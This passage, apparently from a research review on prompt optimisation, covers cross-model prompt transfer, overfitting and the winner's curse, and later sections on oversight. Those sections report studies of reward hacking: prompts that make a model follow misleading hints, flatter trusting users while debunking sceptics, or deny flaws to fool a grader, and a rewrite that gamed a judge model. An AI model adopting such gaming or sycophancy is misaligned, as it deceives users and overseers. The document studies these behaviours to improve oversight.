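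But ℓ_R appears with a minus sign in both quantities, which can create a correlation by itself. Suppose a borrowed prompt halves all the recipient's log-odds. The shift is then −ℓ_R/2, which will often correlate positively with ℓ_S − ℓ_R even if the prompt is unrelated to the source. Qwen 2.5-14B moved "towards" every source, so it may just have become less confident under any new prompt.

### Black-box prompts for chess

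Borrowed prompts did better in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle gives the model a position as text and a list of legal moves, and counts as solved only if the model finds every move of the solution. Lesort and colleagues ran six black-box search methods on eight models, starting from "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it on the seven others. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was tested with the other models' prompts but supplied none, because no search had improved its own.

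Of the 49 combinations, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt optimised for Jev 1.13 raised accuracy on all seven other models, by between 0.18 points (one puzzle out of 559) and 3.10 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, up to 7.6 points on average, but that prompt lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models.

The 3.10-point gain was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.49% to 17.59% with a prompt optimised for Jev. That is 1.31 points above the 16.28% average of the best method run on DeepSeek itself (a negative shortfall). The searches run on DeepSeek had missed a good prompt, and trying prompts from other models is one way to find it. The result doesn't mean that a prompt written for Jev is inherently better suited to DeepSeek than one written for DeepSeek.

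Lesort and colleagues report that four models, including DeepSeek, improved significantly with prompts optimised for other models. The result for one of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5, is less convincing because it gave identical answers in every repeat, so they marked any change as significant. They also selected each prompt by its score on the same 559 puzzles they used for testing. This inflates the scores on the model each prompt was optimised for, and may inflate the transfer results if a prompt happens to suit those puzzles.

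The starting prompts may explain part of the difference between chess and ANLI. The one-sentence chess prompt contains no advice on how to choose a move, so a search could add something that many models lacked. The ANLI baseline already included the instruction to choose among the three labels, so the remaining gains may have come largely from correcting each model's own biases. For example, a prompt that discourages "neutral" will help a model that gives that answer too often but hurt one that gives it too rarely.

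*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a third black-box result. Its method, GRACE, used DeepSeek-R1 to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3. The paper reports that these prompts transferred to other models better than prompts from rival methods. As with GReaTer, this doesn't show that the transferred prompts were better than the ones those models started with.

### Knowledge of the task or quirks of the model?

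The chess results suggest that Flash Lite's prompt may have been hard to transfer because worked examples help Flash Lite more than they help other models. Four of the six search methods can add worked examples, and doing so raised Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to between 32.4% and 33.9%. GEPA, which wrote mainly instructions, reached only 27.0%. But the simplest of the four, which adds examples without changing the instruction, lowered the accuracy of four of the other models even when the search was run on those models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost 8.5 points.

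Flash Lite therefore benefits from examples in a way that many other models don't. One possible reason is that it normally answers in about 14 tokens, whereas Luna writes about 1,500 per move. Examples that show only a final answer could make Luna less likely to work out the position.

Jev's prompt may have transferred better to other models because Jev picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. It can't make an illegal move or format its answer badly, so a search on Jev can raise the score only by improving its choice of moves. On other models, a search can also raise the score by preventing such errors. Muse Spark 1.2, for example, gave illegal or unreadable moves 9% of the time. Preventing these errors doesn't help a model that doesn't make them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it is based on only one prompt from one unusual model.

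On a counting task from BIG-Bench Hard, the prompt "Use only addition" scored 90% on both Llama and Gemma-2-9B, while the prompt optimised for Gemma scored 87%. "Use only addition" seems to reflect knowledge of the task, because adding up the items is a sensible way for any model to count them.

### Fluency and length

Fluency doesn't explain the results above very well. GReaTer's prompt for tracking objects includes the phrase "until you get to as given above Alice has got originaly the following", yet it scored 85% on Gemma-2-9B, the same as Gemma's own prompt. GradPO's edits were mostly fluent but transferred poorly. Readable prompts might seem more likely to transfer because all these models learned from ordinary text, while a search fits a nonsense string such as an evil twin to one model's probabilities.

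The garbled prompt contains recognisable advice to go through the swaps one step at a time, starting from what Alice originally had. Recognisable advice may matter more than correct grammar when a prompt is used on another model. A proper test would vary fluency while keeping the advice the same, which none of these studies did.

Prompt length doesn't explain how well prompts transfer any better. Flash Lite was the model whose prompt transferred badly, and the best search method for it produced prompts averaging 930 characters. The best GEPA prompts for other models averaged between 2,109 and 3,626 characters. GradPO hardly changed the length of its prompts.

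The content of the extra text probably matters more. GRACE shortens a prompt whenever five rewrites in a row fail to improve it, merging repeated advice and replacing details from particular examples with general guidance. Shi and colleagues designed this step to help the search escape dead ends, but it could also remove text that suits only the source model. Their main comparison doesn't isolate how shortening a prompt affects transfer.

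In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a hand-written prompt that teaches a model, by example, to turn programming requests into logical expressions. A program repeatedly deleted parts of the example, keeping a deletion only if the model's output on two test inputs still matched the original. It removed an average of 65% of the characters across six models, and tended to keep identifiers and logical expressions and delete ordinary prose.

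The amount ranged from an average of 44% for Mistral-Small-24B to 86% for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models generally needed less text, although the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needed less than Mistral. Transfer depended on both the source and the recipient, since some models' shortened prompts also worked on other models, and some models could use the shortened prompts of most others.

This suggests how optimised prompts might fail on a new model. If much of a prompt has no effect on the source model, removing or correcting that text won't improve the score in a search that tests only that model, but the text may affect the new model. A search that removes everything the source model doesn't need may also delete something the new model does need. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened hand-written examples and used only two test inputs, so their study supports this idea indirectly.

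### Does transfer work better from small models to large ones?

Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models worked on larger ones, but not the other way round. They also cite the GEPA paper, where prompts optimised on a small model beat rival methods run directly on a larger one. A simple explanation is that a small model needs clear, explicit instructions, which a larger model can also follow. A prompt tuned on a large model may leave out steps that a small one needs.

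Some newer results fit this. Jev solved only 7.3% of the chess puzzles with the starting prompt, and the prompt optimised on it helped stronger models. Das and colleagues also tested GPT-4's prompts on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The best set averaged 46.0%, compared with 53.6% for the prompts GReaTer optimised on that model.

But these comparisons vary more than model size. The small Llama model's own prompts came from a different search method, and Jev's output works differently from that of the other chess models. In Das and colleagues' main test, prompts transferred much better from Llama-3-8B to Gemma-2-9B than in the other direction, although the two models are nearly the same size. A clean test would use several sizes from one model family, the same search method for each, and the receiving model's starting score as the baseline.

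### Optimising on several models at once

All the transfer tests above optimised each prompt on a single model. A search could instead score every candidate on *K* models and maximise the average,

(1/*K*) Σ *Aₖ*(*p*),

where *Aₖ*(*p*) is the accuracy of model *k* under prompt *p*. Suppose one candidate changes the accuracy of three models by +8, −2 and −3 points, and another by +2, +2 and +1. A search on the first model alone would choose the first candidate, whose average gain is 1.0. A joint search would choose the second, whose average gain is 1.7. The first model gives up six points so that the other two improve.

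A joint search, which optimises one prompt for several models, should favour prompts that don't rely on one model's quirks, but separate tests are needed to show whether those prompts also work better on models outside the search. The compute needed to run the target models grows with their number. A joint search also can't fix opposite faults with one prompt. If Qwen outputs "yes" too often and Gemma too rarely, any wording that simply makes "yes" more likely will improve Gemma's results but worsen Qwen's.

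Gradients are harder to use across model families because each family splits text into different tokens. GReaTer and GCG estimate the effect of inserting particular tokens from one model's vocabulary, and another model's vocabulary may not contain those tokens. To avoid this problem, researchers can use models that share a vocabulary, or use one model's gradients to choose candidate changes and then test the resulting text on all the models.

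Someone who cares about only one recipient model has a cheaper option, which is to collect prompts already optimised for other models, add the recipient's own optimised prompt and its starting prompt, and test them all on the recipient. In the chess experiment, this would have given DeepSeek a better prompt than any of the six search methods found for it. The final choice needs puzzles or questions that none of the searches used, because picking the best of many prompts on examples from the searches will overstate the gain.

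## Do optimised prompts hold up on new examples and other tasks?

Optimised prompts usually improve accuracy on new examples, but by less than on the examples used in the search. Overfitting contributes to this gap in two ways. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. It can also fill a prompt with rules that fit the search examples and few others.

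### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a search tests 100 prompts that are all truly 70% accurate, each on its own random sample of 50 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt should score about 86%. On new examples it will score about 70%, like the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also makes the usual margins of error wrong for the winner.

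Real searches usually score every prompt on the same examples, so an easy set raises all the scores. If half of the error variance is shared across prompts, the expected best score in this example falls to about 81.5%.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the part due to luck. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, *e* that of the scoring noise they don't share, and σ = √(*s*² + *e*²) that of their measured scores. The best of *K* candidates leads the average candidate by σ*κ*, where *κ* is about 1.03 for four candidates and 2.5 for 100. Only a fraction *s*²/σ² of that lead is real. With *s* = 3 points and *e* = 4 points, the best of four leads by about 5.2 points, of which 1.9 are real and 3.3 are luck.

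Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a Qwen model repeatedly wrote four new versions of an instruction and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of selection examples. They then tested the final instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. Scores on the selection examples were 13 to 20 points higher than on the 600 questions when the loop used 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

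They found the same problem in GEPA, the black-box method that combines textual feedback with evolution. The table shows GEPA's gains in percentage points with 16 validation examples.

| Task | Gain on the validation examples | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

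GEPA's published gains don't have this problem, because they were measured on separate test sets. But someone who runs GEPA and looks only at the validation score could easily conclude that the prompt has improved when it hasn't.

With 256 validation examples, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's prompts were no better, though. When Hu and Tang allowed a longer search, GEPA gained 18.5 points on TREC with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256. A larger validation set means more evaluations per candidate, so the search with 256 examples had found only nine prompts by then, compared with 91 for the search with 16. More examples did help MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed pool of instructions. It gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 examples and 5.8 with 16.

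Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final prompts in Hu and Tang's tests. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused examples at the end did make the reported gain more accurate, removing the average bias and cutting the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so detecting an improvement of a few points takes hundreds of examples.

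Selecting a prompt using very few examples can also lead to a bad choice. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found about a 27% chance that selecting a prompt this way would lower accuracy by about 13% compared with picking one at random.

### Does a likelihood score reduce the error?

Scoring prompts with token probabilities can remove the noise that comes from sampling answers. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. Its accuracy is 70%, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.21. Of this, 0.04 comes from the choice of question and 0.17 from sampling the answer. Averaging the probabilities instead of the sampled results removes the 0.17. On 50 examples, the standard error falls from 6.5 points to 2.8, and the highest score expected among 100 equally good prompts falls from 86% to about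 77%.

This saving disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer, because there is no sampling noise to remove. The logarithm can also add noise, since a single confident mistake may outweigh the difference between two good prompts.

Likelihood also measures something other than accuracy, and adding examples doesn't remove that bias. Scoring prompts by likelihood is therefore most likely to help when examples are few, the model samples its answers and the answer format is fixed. The comparison by Cho and colleagues, in which training accuracy did better, doesn't test this case because their target models always chose the most probable label.

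### Do fluent prompts generalise better?

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason to favour fluent prompts. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how far a prompt's training accuracy can exceed its true accuracy.

A simple version starts with one prompt, fixed in advance. The probability that its accuracy on *n* examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most *e*^(−2*n*ε²). A search considers many prompts, and any of them could get lucky. So give each prompt *p* its own allowance for failure, δ*P*(*p*), where *P*(*p*) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any prompt breaks its limit is at most δ. Setting *e*^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ*P*(*p*) and solving for ε gives

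gap ≤ √[(ln 1/*P*(*p*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*n*].

The bound covers every prompt at once, so it holds for the chosen prompt however the search found it. But *P* serves as a prior, so one must fix it before seeing the examples. The table uses δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence. A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, and 3 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

| Prompt | Examples | ln 1/*P*(*p*) | Largest gap |
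|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens at 3 nats each | 1,000 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 20 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 1,000 | 216 | 0.33 |
| 280 tokens at 3 nats each | 1,000 | 840 | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens at 3 nats each | 50 | 60 | 0.79 |

Akinwande and colleagues use a slightly looser form, which gives 0.19 and 0.34 for the first two rows.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on prompts for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. A greedy search tried every token in the vocabulary at each step, and LLaMA-7B supplied the prior. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best version had a training error of 2.3%, a test error of 2.8% and a bound of 6.3%. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random, training and test accuracy fell together, so the prompts could not memorise the wrong labels.

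With only 20 examples per class on CIFAR-10, the training error was 2.0%, but the test error was 13.8% and the bound was 63%. A short prompt can therefore overfit substantially when data are scarce, as they usually are in prompt optimisation.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to tighten the bound for small samples by conditioning the prior on a description of the task. A prompt about hate speech is much more probable when it follows a statement that the task is to detect hate speech. They ran ProTeGi's search with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 150 to 300 examples, minimising the bound instead of the training error. This produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. Searching for accuracy alone produced a long definition with a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%).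 One would expect this result if fluency protects against overfitting, but the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap.

### What the bound does not show

The bound is an upper limit on test error, so a looser bound for nonsense prompts doesn't mean that they generalise worse. In Akinwande and colleagues' experiments, restricting the search to tokens to which LLaMA assigned high probability tightened the bound but slightly raised the test error.

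Length can matter more than fluency. In the table, 20 random tokens have a smaller gap than 280 fluent ones. GradPO's prompts are about that long, and GEPA's can fill a page. A fluent token adds less to the gap than a random one, but a page of instructions contains many tokens and has room for many special cases.

Because the bound limits only the difference between two accuracies, both of which could be low, it also doesn't show whether a prompt is good. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) formally separates the error in estimating performance from the error that remains when a prompt cannot convey the task to the model. More examples reduce the first error but can't remove the second.

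The bound also assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same population as future inputs, so it does not cover a change of task. It applies to accuracy, but not directly to log-likelihood, which has no lower limit. It also requires that the examples were not in the target model's training data, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check for CLIP.

Anyone with 1,000 examples can get a stronger guarantee more simply by keeping 500 out of the search and testing only the final prompt on them. The same inequality then limits the gap to 0.055, whether or not the prompt is fluent.

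### Answers gained and lost

Even on a proper test set, a small net gain in accuracy can hide large changes in which answers are right. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong after GPT-5 rewrote a prompt up to three times. The table shows five of their nine combinations of task and target model, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

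| Task and target model | Validation change | Test change | Test answers gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hearsay evidence, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Identifying hearsay evidence, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Six MMLU exam subjects, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Following exact instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Hiding private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |

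The last two prompts look like clear improvements. The second hearsay prompt changed 13 of 49 answers for a net gain of one. If the prompt made no real difference, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would have a standard error of √13, or about 3.6 answers. A gain of one is therefore no evidence of improvement, even though validation accuracy had risen from 76% to 96%. Someone replacing a prompt in a working product might also care more about the six new errors than the net gain of one.

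Hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following questions, one result changed. With their edited prompt for the same model, ten results changed. The edits probably caused most of those changes, although a single rerun gives only a rough baseline.

Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The optimiser model had read the validation questions, so its rewrites could fit them directly. In a separate check on hearsay, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately showed the optimiser the test questions, and accuracy on them reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the questions were hidden. A prompt in ordinary English can evidently contain a lot of information about particular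 cases.

Optimised prompts can still improve scores on new subject matter when the kind of task stays the same. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that chose prompts for a research assistant using 24 validation tasks. On 500 test tasks on topics absent from the search, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than on the validation tasks but far larger than chance would explain.

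### From chess puzzles to chess play

Lesort and colleagues tested whether their chess prompts, optimised on puzzles, also helped in full games. For three models, they compared the original prompt with the best optimised one in games against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Each game began from the starting position or one of eight common openings, and the model made at most ten moves.

They measured regret, the difference between Stockfish's evaluations of the best available move and the model's move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). In the table, each arrow runs from the original prompt's result to the optimised prompt's, and the puzzle scores are averages for each model's best search method.

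| Model | Puzzles solved (%) | Mean regret per move | Games lost by checkmate, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 → 33.9 | 56 → 53 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 → 16.3 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 → 10.4 | 7,094 → 7,030 | 14 → 9 |

None of the reductions in mean regret was statistically significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the test had little chance of detecting an improvement because the mean varied by hundreds or thousands of centipawns between repeats. Missing a checkmate or walking into one adds thousands of centipawns to the regret, so a few blunders dominate the mean. Both models lost fewer games by checkmate with the optimised prompts, which hints at some benefit.

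Flash Lite's result is more informative because its regret varied much less. Its puzzle accuracy rose by more than seven points, but its regret fell by only about three centipawns, and its illegal attempts rose from 5 in 278 to 10 in 267. One plausible reason is that every puzzle contains a decisive move, whereas most positions in an ordinary opening do not, so advice to look for checks and captures would help much more with puzzles.

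### Harder versions of a task

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between tasks more directly in *TextReg*. They optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, tracking three swapped objects, and GSM8K. They then tested the prompts on versions of the first two tasks with five and seven objects, and on two other sets of arithmetic problems. All the methods used textual feedback from GPT-4o. The table gives the average accuracy over the six new datasets, in percent.

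| Target model | Standard step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.9 | 59.1 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.7 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 78.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 80.4 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the standard prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. But on tracking seven objects, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 48.5% to 66.7%, presumably because a good procedure for three objects also works for seven.

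Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to prompts that grow longer while their rules become narrower. For example, an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few counting questions, while one to list each item before counting applies to all of them. Their method, TextReg, discards feedback that fits only particular examples and gives priority to feedback that keeps recurring. If a rewrite makes the prompt longer or narrower, TextReg has the optimiser model shorten or generalise it. TextReg beat the standard prompt in 21 of the 24 combinations, and removing any of its three parts lowered accuracy.

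The search ran on Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment changes the model as well as the task. Some of the losses may come from the change of model. That would fit the uneven results, since TextGrad helped Llama-3.1 but hurt Phi.

White-box search can produce equally narrow prompts, such as PMPO's algebra prompt, which drifted towards geometry. Ho and colleagues' gradient-optimised suffixes also rarely carried over to Llama's answers to follow-up questions until the loss included some of those answers. A gradient reflects only the examples in the loss, so a prompt meant for harder or related tasks needs to be trained on some examples of those tasks and tested on others that were not used in the search.

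## What can optimised prompts reveal about a model's behaviour?

Prompt search can help people oversee AI systems even when it adds little accuracy, because its result is text. A reviewer can read the prompt, delete a line or go back to an earlier version. Training instead stores what a model learns in billions of weights, which nobody can read directly.

Being able to read an optimised prompt is most useful when the score that drives the search has a flaw. Reward hacking means exploiting such a flaw to get a higher score without doing the task better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from a production system. One prompt rewrite raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge model scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted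 labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from the prompt. Anyone comparing the old and new prompts could see that those rules were gone, whereas a similar change to a model's weights could not be read in this way.

Wahi also warns that a readable prompt can still have unpredictable effects.

### Three tasks with a flawed reward

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested how well optimised prompts expose reward hacking. They built three tasks whose rewards contained a deliberate flaw.

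| Task | What the model does | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answers exam questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to users with false or speculative ideas, after seeing notes on how they treated earlier advice | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
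| Word Chain | Links words through common phrases ("rock" to "roll" to "dice"), then criticises its own chain | Claiming the chain has no faults, because the grader reads the criticism |

For each task, they optimised a system prompt with GEPA and trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. They then compared prompted and trained models that exploited the flaw at similar rates, checking whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it.

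A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it. On all three tasks, the trained models mentioned it less consistently than the prompts did. One sycophancy prompt sorted users into "The Skeptic", who checks advice with professionals, and "The Believer", who acts on it without review. It told the model to debunk the Skeptic's suspicions and validate the Believer's. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling the user, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

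Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can exploit the reward without planning. A trained model can pick the hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, and the written reasoning often reveals them, so the advantage of prompts may be smaller there. Whatever the task, though, a reviewer can read a prompt once, before the model is in use. Written reasoning appears only as each case comes up, so a strategy for rare inputs can stay hidden for a long time.

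A developer could also use these prompts to repair a reward before training a model on it. For example, they might remove stray hints from the questions after seeing the Hinted MMLU prompts, or hide the model's commentary from the grader after seeing the Word Chain prompts. The prompts can reveal harmless incentives too. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often told the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals. This matched one of the reward's requirements, that replies to those users suggest talking to a human.

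### Editing out the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. In general, exploitation and the flawed reward fell, while true performance rose.

The reward falls because of how the tasks work. Suppose half the exam questions include hints to wrong answers, and a model that ignores the hints answers 80% of all questions correctly. If a prompt makes the model follow every hint, it earns the reward on all the hinted questions and 80% of the others. Its score is then 90%, but its true accuracy is only 40%. Deleting the instruction brings accuracy back to 80% but lowers the score to between 40% and 50%, because the model now earns the reward on a hinted question only if it happens to make the hinted mistake. A developer who looked only at the score would reject the edit. Biddulph and Carroll could measure true performance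 because they had designed the flaws themselves, but a developer whose reward has an unknown flaw needs a separate measure of quality.

Sometimes the edited prompt still encouraged the exploit, though less than the original did. In some Hinted MMLU questions, the hint was a fake program that appeared to grade the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the program's answer more often, although it doesn't mention copying. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the exploit had a similar effect. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot text that still encourages the exploit, since each search produces only one prompt to check. They don't report testing this with human reviewers.

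An optimised prompt can also omit a habit the model already had. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked for ruthless criticism, but the model often wrote none even before the search began, so no instruction to skip the criticism was needed. Biddulph and Carroll had to make the request more forceful before they could study how the reward changed the model's behaviour. An optimised prompt shows how behaviour changed during the search, so a reviewer who treats it as a full description of the model could miss problems that were there from the start.

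On two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may have failed to find the right prompts. The gap narrowed when GEPA was given a trained model's responses, even without that model's written reasoning, so the search caused at least part of the gap.

### What token probabilities could add

GEPA scores a prompt by the reward the model gets when using it, but the prompted model can match a trained model's reward with a different strategy. A search that uses token probabilities could test more directly whether a prompt explains what training changed, by looking for a prompt that makes the original model likely to produce outputs sampled from the trained model.

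Let *P*₁ be the trained model's probabilities and *P*₀ the original model's. For outputs *y*₁ to *yₙ* that the trained model gave to inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the remaining difference under prompt *p* is approximately

*D*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ [log *P*₁(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) − log *P*₀(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *p*)].

This is the KL divergence from earlier, with the trained model in place of the hidden prompt, so, as before, ranking prompts requires only the text and the original model's probabilities. With both models' probabilities, one can also calculate how much of the change a prompt accounts for, which a reward score can't show. If *D* is 40 without a prompt and 10 with one, the prompt accounts for three-quarters of the change.

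A prompt can account for a high share of the change in a model's behaviour and still miss the part an overseer cares about. Suppose training raises the chance of choosing a hinted answer from 10% to 95% and also changes the style of the accompanying 200-token explanation. The change of answer adds about 2 to the divergence, while a change of style that adds 0.05 per token contributes 10. A prompt that copies the style perfectly and never mentions hints would then account for 83% of the change. It would be safer to measure the divergence separately on the tokens that express the decision.

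*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a search of nearly this kind. The method samples responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning, keeps those that pass an automatic check, and uses gradients to train a soft prompt that makes the original model likely to write them. It divides the loss by each response's length so that long responses don't dominate. A soft prompt suits the paper's aim of passing on a skill, but a reviewer can't read it as text. An audit would also need to keep the responses that failed the check, since they are part of the model's behaviour.

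Searching over real tokens with gradients would probably produce an unreadable string, like the evil twins described earlier. An overseer would then know that some string reproduces the behaviour without knowing what the behaviour is. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge this risk for gradient methods such as GCG, but they don't expect it from GEPA unless someone trains the optimiser model to write unreadable prompts. Training an optimiser model on accuracy alone could have the same effect by accident, because that reward doesn't favour readable text.

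A reasonable compromise would be to have a language model write the candidates and use likelihood to choose among them. Probabilities could also help find hints left over in an edited prompt. A program could mask one sentence at a time, as PMPO does, and record how much the probability of the hinted answer falls. Masking the sentence about a grading script should cause a large drop, even though that sentence describes no exploit. Biddulph and Carroll already shorten prompts by removing text that doesn't contribute to the reward, which makes the remaining instructions easier to review.

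Access to token probabilities also makes it possible to compare two models without searching for prompts. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* takes a model's next-token scores before and after a round of training, and exaggerates the difference between them when generating text. Rare behaviours that the training introduced should then appear more often, though someone still has to read the samples to work out what they have in common.

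### Searching for the prompt behind an output

An auditor can also start from a worrying output and search for an ordinary prompt that leads to it. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) frames this as a search for a prompt *x* and an output *o* with a high score *φ*(*x*, *o*), which describes the behaviour of interest, such as naming a certain person. The model must also produce *o* after *x* when it always takes the most probable next token.

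That last condition is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. The search instead maximises

*φ*(*x*, *o*) + *λ* log *P*(*o* | *x*),

where *λ* sets the weight of the likelihood. If *P*(*o* | *x*) is above one half, every token of *o* must have a probability above one half when its turn comes, so the model is certain to write it.

ARCA works much like AutoPrompt, but it averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using the gradient at the current one, which should give better estimates for replacements far from the current token. Both methods were used to search for prompts that would lead GPT-2 (762 million parameters) to produce the name of each of the 100 US senators then in office. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. When prompts could contain only lower-case tokens, the rates fell to 55% and 30%.

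Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name John Cornyn, who represents Texas. For Florida's governor, it gave Rick Scott, who had already left that office. Because these prompts are fragments, they are weak evidence of how the model would answer a direct question.

Many other prompts were gibberish. Jones and colleagues got more natural ones by adding a perplexity penalty and fixing the opening words. A search for French prompts with English completions still returned "faire affluent lieu versdu", which no French speaker would write. The score rated each word separately, so a list of French-looking fragments could score well. The search also found text that neural networks for detecting offensive language misclassified, so the researchers used a simpler word-by-word score instead.

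### Training a model to find the prompts

ARCA starts a new search for every output. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained a model, called an investigator, that reads a wanted output and writes prompts for it. The training works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a large set of ordinary prompts and save its responses.
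2. Train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response.
3. Give the investigator new outputs, have it write several prompts for each, and read off how probable each prompt makes the output. Train it to prefer the prompts that score higher.
4. Repeat step 3 with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would write.

The third step needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. Without the fourth step, the investigator learns only one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the output word for word. In a test on web text, the third step improved the average log-likelihood score from −1.23 to −0.92 but reduced the variety of the prompts, measured by entropy, from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining the investigators from four rounds raised the entropy to 1.43.

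The full objective adds up three things,

E[log *P*(*y* | *x*)] + *β*₁*H* − *β*₂*C*,

where *H* is the entropy of the investigator's prompts and *C* is the average fluency penalty, −log *P*(*x*). If *β*₁ and *β*₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to *P*(*y* | *x*) · *P*(*x*), the same quantity that BayesPrompt later used to search one answer at a time.

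An auditor often knows the kind of behaviour to look for but not the exact words. One investigator can then write a response that a judge model rates as matching a description of the behaviour, and another can find a prompt that produces that response. Li and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1 8B with 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions. For 85.2% of the claims, at least one of 25 prompts led the model to support the claim. They also used descriptions of unusual personalities from a psychiatric manual, such as someone who suppresses unwanted thoughts with repetitive actions, with a success rate of 80.7%.

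These rates are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. With 25 attempts, an 85% success rate is possible even if each prompt works only about 7% of the time. The same Llama model also served as both target and judge. Most of the success came from the second step of the training, since an investigator that had only learned to predict prompts from responses already reached 81.7% on the false claims and 75.5% on the personalities.

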